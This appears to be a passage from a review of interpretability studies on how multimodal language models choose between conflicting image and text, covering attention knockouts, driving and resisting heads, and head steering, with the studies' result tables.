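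| Question | No change | Router head | Image promotion head | Caption promotion head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, image | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
| Pascal VOC, caption | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10, image | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10, caption | 98.3 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| Bird colours, image | 59.4 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 40.3 |
| Bird colours, caption | 78.1 | 73.2 | 43.5 | 95.6 |

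The image promotion head improved accuracy on questions about the image on every dataset, but on Pascal VOC it raised that accuracy by less than five points and lowered accuracy on questions about the caption by 31. The router head improved accuracy on both kinds of question on Pascal VOC. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, it raised accuracy on image questions by about ten points, but the model still got more than half of them wrong, so one router head has only limited control over the choice between image and text.

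Multiplying a head's output doesn't change how that head divides its attention, although it may change attention in later layers. Two models could therefore have heads with the same attention pattern but give different answers, because those heads' outputs have a stronger effect in one model. An explanation based only on the balance of attention leaves out this possibility.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the image's label and the caption's label from each model's internal states. On Pascal VOC, both classifiers were highly accurate after the early layers, even for InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, which usually followed the image. Those models therefore had not missed the caption. But each caption was a single short sentence, so the result is little evidence about whether models overlook long text.

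The more clearly the final layer's states grouped the examples by the requested source's label instead of the other source's, the more often the model answered correctly. The correlation was 0.94 across models, datasets and types of question.

### Image and text information meets at the instruction

*Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added an instruction to MC² items that told the model which source to follow, such as "You should follow the textual context rather than the visual content." It then used attention knockouts to trace how information from the image and the passage reaches the answer. Each knockout blocked one route in all the heads of three neighbouring layers.

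In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, blocking the direct route from the requested source to the answer made little difference, but blocking the route from that source to the instruction made the requested answer much less likely. A larger version of InternVL3 and a small DeepSeek model showed the same pattern.

The words that name the source to follow seem to matter because of their meaning rather than their position just before the answer. The prompt also contained a formatting request, such as to answer with a single word, and blocking the route to that request's words had little effect, even when the researchers swapped the order of the two requests.

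The researchers converted the states of the instruction tokens at each layer into scores for the two candidate answers, to find out when the model settles on one. On items where the model followed the instruction, the eventual answer had the higher score about half the time in the early layers, which is the chance rate, and more than 95% of the time in deeper ones. Blocking the route from the instruction to the answer in those deeper layers sharply reduced how often the model followed the instruction.

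Gupta and colleagues found that the instruction also matters partway through a longer answer. They asked models to name the fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated maths problem written in the prompt. LLaVA-OneVision-7B normally attempted the maths problem 83.9% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when they blocked attention to the instruction at the point where it switched tasks.

Attention to the image mattered at a different point, when the model produced the fruit's name. Blocking the image at that point lowered the share of correct answers from 64.9% to 15.0%, but blocking it during the introductory words "the fruit in the image is" raised the share to 70.9%.

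Two other papers add to the evidence that text tokens pass on information from the image. According to *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), this information enters the text tokens in the early and middle layers, then moves from them to the last token in the late layers. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) masked a small set of text tokens on which attention concentrates in two versions of LLaVA. The models' F1 scores on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the image, fell by 43 and 47 points.

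Low attention from the answer token to the original passage may not protect the model if the instruction tokens already carry a false claim. We also learn little from an even split of attention at the answer token if the model has already chosen between image and text at the instruction tokens.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues, though, tell the model which source to follow, which most tests of misleading text don't do. The pizza question itself contains no words that name a source. The model might combine image and text information at "veggie" instead, but these experiments don't test that.

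In a captioning task with misleading text, blocking the route from the image to the instruction in three layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B cut METEOR, a score for similarity to human captions, from 20.0 to 2.3. Blocking the route from the image to the generated words left the score at 20.0. The size of the drop also calls for caution, because the model may have broken down instead of switching to the misleading text, as may have happened in the similar knockout by Kaduri and colleagues.

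### A few heads can change which source the model follows

Zhang, Xu and colleagues then scored each head by how far its output at the instruction tokens favoured the requested answer over the competing one. Only a few heads in the deeper layers had a strong effect. The researchers zeroed the outputs of the 40 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and tested the model on items where it had followed the instruction. The share on which it followed an instruction to use the text fell by about 60 percentage points. Zeroing 40 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

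Amplifying 30 of these heads had the opposite effect, making the model follow the instruction on up to about 60% of the items where it had previously disobeyed. When the multiplier was too large, this figure fell almost to zero, probably because the amplification disrupted the model's ability to produce normal language.

Removing 30 heads did little damage to the model's general abilities. Accuracy on TextVQA, which has questions about text in pictures, stayed at about 63%, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3% to 66.9%. The researchers did not report these checks for the 40 heads that produced the 60-point drop.

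When the model disobeyed, its attention layers still tended to push the instruction tokens towards the requested answer. The networks that process each token separately had a less consistent effect and may sometimes have pushed the other way. So at least some failures may not come from attention favouring the wrong source. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests both kinds of component in a related conflict, where a picture, such as one of a blue strawberry, contradicts the model's stored knowledge.

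The timing of failures also suggests that models can lose image information after it reaches their internal states. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) estimated the probability of each answer at every layer. When models gave the wrong answer suggested by the text, the answer supported by the image had been more probable until the late layers.

### Heads that drive errors and heads that resist them

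Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied questions that assume something false about a picture, as a question about the broccoli on the pepper pizza would. They ran each of five models on such a question and on a neutral question about the same picture. They then copied the output of one head from the neutral run into the run with the false assumption, and measured the change in

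A = log p(false answer) − log p(true answer)

A head's importance is A before the copy minus A after it, averaged over 256 items. If the false answer is four times as likely as the true one before the copy and twice as likely after it, the importance is log 4 − log 2, or about 0.69. A positive value means the head had been pushing the model towards the false answer, so the researchers call it a driving head. They call heads with negative values resisting heads.

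In all five models, the driving heads had more combined importance than the resisting heads, 1.51 times as much on average. Resistance was more concentrated, with the five strongest resisting heads supplying 27.2% of it, whereas the five strongest driving heads supplied 14.0% of all driving importance. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this imbalance biases models towards the false assumption.

The larger total for driving heads is weak evidence of what causes the error. Heads can interact, so their effects need not add up exactly, but if they roughly did, their sum would be close to the whole effect of the false assumption. When the assumption misleads a model, that whole effect favours the false answer, so the driving heads would have to outweigh the resisting heads. The ratio of driving to resisting effects would then describe the error without explaining it.

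The researchers got stronger evidence by setting groups of heads to zero while the models answered. Removing driving heads made all five models follow fewer false assumptions, removing resisting heads made them follow more, and removing random heads changed little. They also trained a detector to recognise a conflict from the resisting heads' outputs, and removed the driving heads only when it found one. The table shows the results in per cent.

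| Model | False assumption followed, no change | Driving heads always off | Driving heads off if conflict detected | Neutral questions correct, no change | Neutral questions correct, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 73.5 | 68.8 |
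| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 63.4 | 56.9 |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed about half as many false assumptions without its driving heads. LLaVA-7B still followed two-thirds of them with 64 heads removed, so the selected heads account for only part of its errors. Even with the detector, LLaVA-7B and InternVL3-8B also became less accurate on neutral questions. The heads may help answer those questions, or the detector may have removed them when there was no conflict.

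Jiang and colleagues classify a head as driving or resisting by its effect on the answer, regardless of what it attends to, so the balance between these heads is different from the balance of attention between image and text. A driving head might attend mostly to the image but pass on information that favours the false answer. A model could also split its attention evenly between image and text and still have much stronger driving heads than resisting ones.

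### Steering attention in selected heads

Most of these experiments change what heads output. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, also changed where selected heads attend, which tests the role of attention more directly. To choose the heads, they ran each item three times, with the image only, with the passage only and with both. They copied the output of each head from the two single-source runs into the run with both sources, and measured the change in

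Δ = log p(image's answer) − log p(text's answer)

A head scores highly if copying its image-only output raises Δ and copying its text-only output lowers Δ. The score is the smaller of the two effects, or zero if either goes in the wrong direction, averaged over the items. Ten MC² items were enough to pick out 30 "arbitration heads" in each of four models.

To steer a model towards the image, the researchers changed the attention scores in these heads as follows:

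image tokens: s′ = s + αc  
text tokens: s′ = s − αc

Here s is the original score before softmax, α is 30, and c is the head's importance relative to the strongest head, from 0 to 1. For the strongest head, this multiplies the ratio of image to text weights by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, so the passage contributes almost nothing to the head's output. The intervention is therefore closer to switching off one source than to balancing the two.

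The table shows how often the models gave the image's answer on MC² (%).

| Model | Image alone | With contradictory text | Steered towards image | Steered towards text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.4 | 47.3 | 79.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.4 | 32.7 | 59.8 | 4.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.8 | 33.5 | 61.0 | 3.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.5 | 30.1 | 51.7 | 1.9 |

Steering towards the image recovered between 41% and 85% of the accuracy the models lost to the contradictory text. It also worked better than a written instruction to answer from the image, which raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy only to 61.1%. But all four models did better still when the researchers removed the text. Steering reduced the text's influence without eliminating it, perhaps because the remaining heads still carried the false claim.

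These results show that attention in a few heads can strongly affect the answer, but not that attention in other heads is unimportant. When Pan and colleagues steered 30 random heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of image answers stayed at 47.5%. This suggests that the choice of heads is crucial, but some of the random heads may have received little or no steering if the researchers kept the method's usual scaling. The method scales the change in each head by c, so a head with a score of zero would not change.

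The results for the 30 lowest-scoring heads fit this suspicion. The share of image answers was 47.2% whether the researchers steered those heads towards the image or the text. The scaling could also explain why steering every head worked almost as well as steering the selected 30 (77.1%), since most of the change would still fall on the high-scoring heads. A fairer control would shift attention by the same amount in each group.

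### Do the heads carry over to other tests and models?

All these studies tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, but they don't report whether they found the same heads. Their methods would probably select different heads. A caption promotion head pushes the model towards the caption whatever the question is, so copying the head's output from a text-only run might change little, in which case Pan and colleagues' method would give it a low score. Jiang and colleagues look for heads that respond to a false assumption in the question, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues look for effects at the instruction tokens.

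The evidence is also mixed on whether one set of heads handles both sources. A router head helps with whichever source the question asks for, which suggests a shared mechanism. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the 40 most important heads for following text with the 40 most important for following images and found only five in both groups. Removing just those five had a negligible effect. Shared heads may exist but contribute little without the heads specific to one source.

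Heads identified on one dataset often have similar effects on other data in the same model. Pan and colleagues found heads using ten MC² items, then used those heads on CLASH, another set of photographs with contradictory text. This raised the share of image answers by 11 to 27 percentage points in the four models. Jiang and colleagues identified driving heads from examples with false assumptions about objects, and removing those heads also reduced errors about attributes and relations. Removing them also reduced text-following on a separate benchmark, SCI-SemanticConflict, with reductions ranging from 4.2 points in LLaVA-7B to 18.7 points in LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

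These findings don't show that particular heads transfer between models. The researchers identified the heads separately in each model, and a head in one model has no fixed counterpart in another. The general pattern recurs, but the layers involved may differ. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* reports that models built from the start for images and text begin to combine them in early layers, while models that join a visual encoder to a language model do much of this in later layers.

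Making a model favour the image can also reduce how much it benefits from correct text. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the MC² passages to agree with the pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 85.4% with the image alone to 94.5% with both image and text. Steering the model towards the image on every item could lose some of that gain, so they developed a version of the method that steers strongly only when the image-only and text-only predictions disagree.

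This version kept most of the benefit of text that agrees with the image, but its test for conflict is imperfect. In a sample of 200 pairs, the test correctly identified 83% of the conflicting inputs and 74% of the agreeing ones. This version also has to run the model on each source separately before producing the final answer.

### Why one model resists better than another

Most of these experiments explain differences between heads or inputs within one model. Driving heads may help explain why LLaVA-NeXT-7B accepts false assumptions, but the experiments don't show why Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepts fewer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B might have weaker driving heads, stronger resisting heads or clearer information about the image. Jiang and colleagues report an average imbalance across models but don't test whether the models with the greatest imbalance make the most errors.

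A model's preference can also change while its heads stay the same. Pan and colleagues blurred the MC² photographs until Qwen3-VL-8B's image-only accuracy fell from 85.4% to 65.1%. When the text contradicted the image, the share of answers that followed the image fell much further, from 47.3% to 3.2%. The blurred photographs had the same dimensions as the originals, so the number of image tokens can't explain the change.

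The format of the question may also affect which source a model follows. Zhang, Ma and colleagues asked each MC² question twice, with its two options in opposite orders, and set aside inconsistent answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the image's answer 52.2% of the time and the text's 35.4%. When Pan and colleagues asked the same model for short written answers on MC², it gave the image's answer 32.7% of the time and the text's 55.3%. A fixed overall preference for one source would not produce this reversal.

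Pan and colleagues' results also provide a rough check on whether models neglect long text. CLASH and MC² both use everyday photographs from the COCO collection, but the passages in MC² are longer. All four models gave the image's answer less often on MC²; for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the rate was 45.7% on CLASH and 33.5% on MC². If the models neglected long text, we would expect them to give the image's answer more often on MC², although the questions and the style of the text also differ.

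Zhang, Ma and colleagues found some evidence linking overall attention to the preference for image answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the ratio of image to text attention was higher for types of question where that preference was stronger. This is a correlation in two models, and differences between the questions could again explain it.

Of these studies, a test by Gupta and colleagues comes closest to a causal explanation of a difference between models. Each item paired a picture with a caption that disagreed about how two objects were positioned, and the model had to report both versions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got both right 50.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Qwen's attention to the image peaked when it described the relation in the picture, while LLaVA attended more to the text at that point.

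The researchers then boosted attention to the image when the model began to describe the relation in the image, and to the caption when it began to describe the relation in the caption. LLaVA's score rose to 49.8%, close to Qwen's score without a boost. Boosting attention to the image throughout the answer instead lowered LLaVA's score to 8.6%. Much of LLaVA's disadvantage may therefore come from attending to the wrong source at particular steps, which average attention over the whole answer could miss.

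This result supports a version of the balance explanation in which timing matters, but the researchers boosted attention in every head, so we can't tell which heads mattered. The comparison of attention patterns is also relative, because they subtracted each model's average attention to each part of the input. Finally, the task rewards a model for accurately reporting the caption's version, so success shows that the model can keep the image and caption apart, but not that it would reject a false caption.
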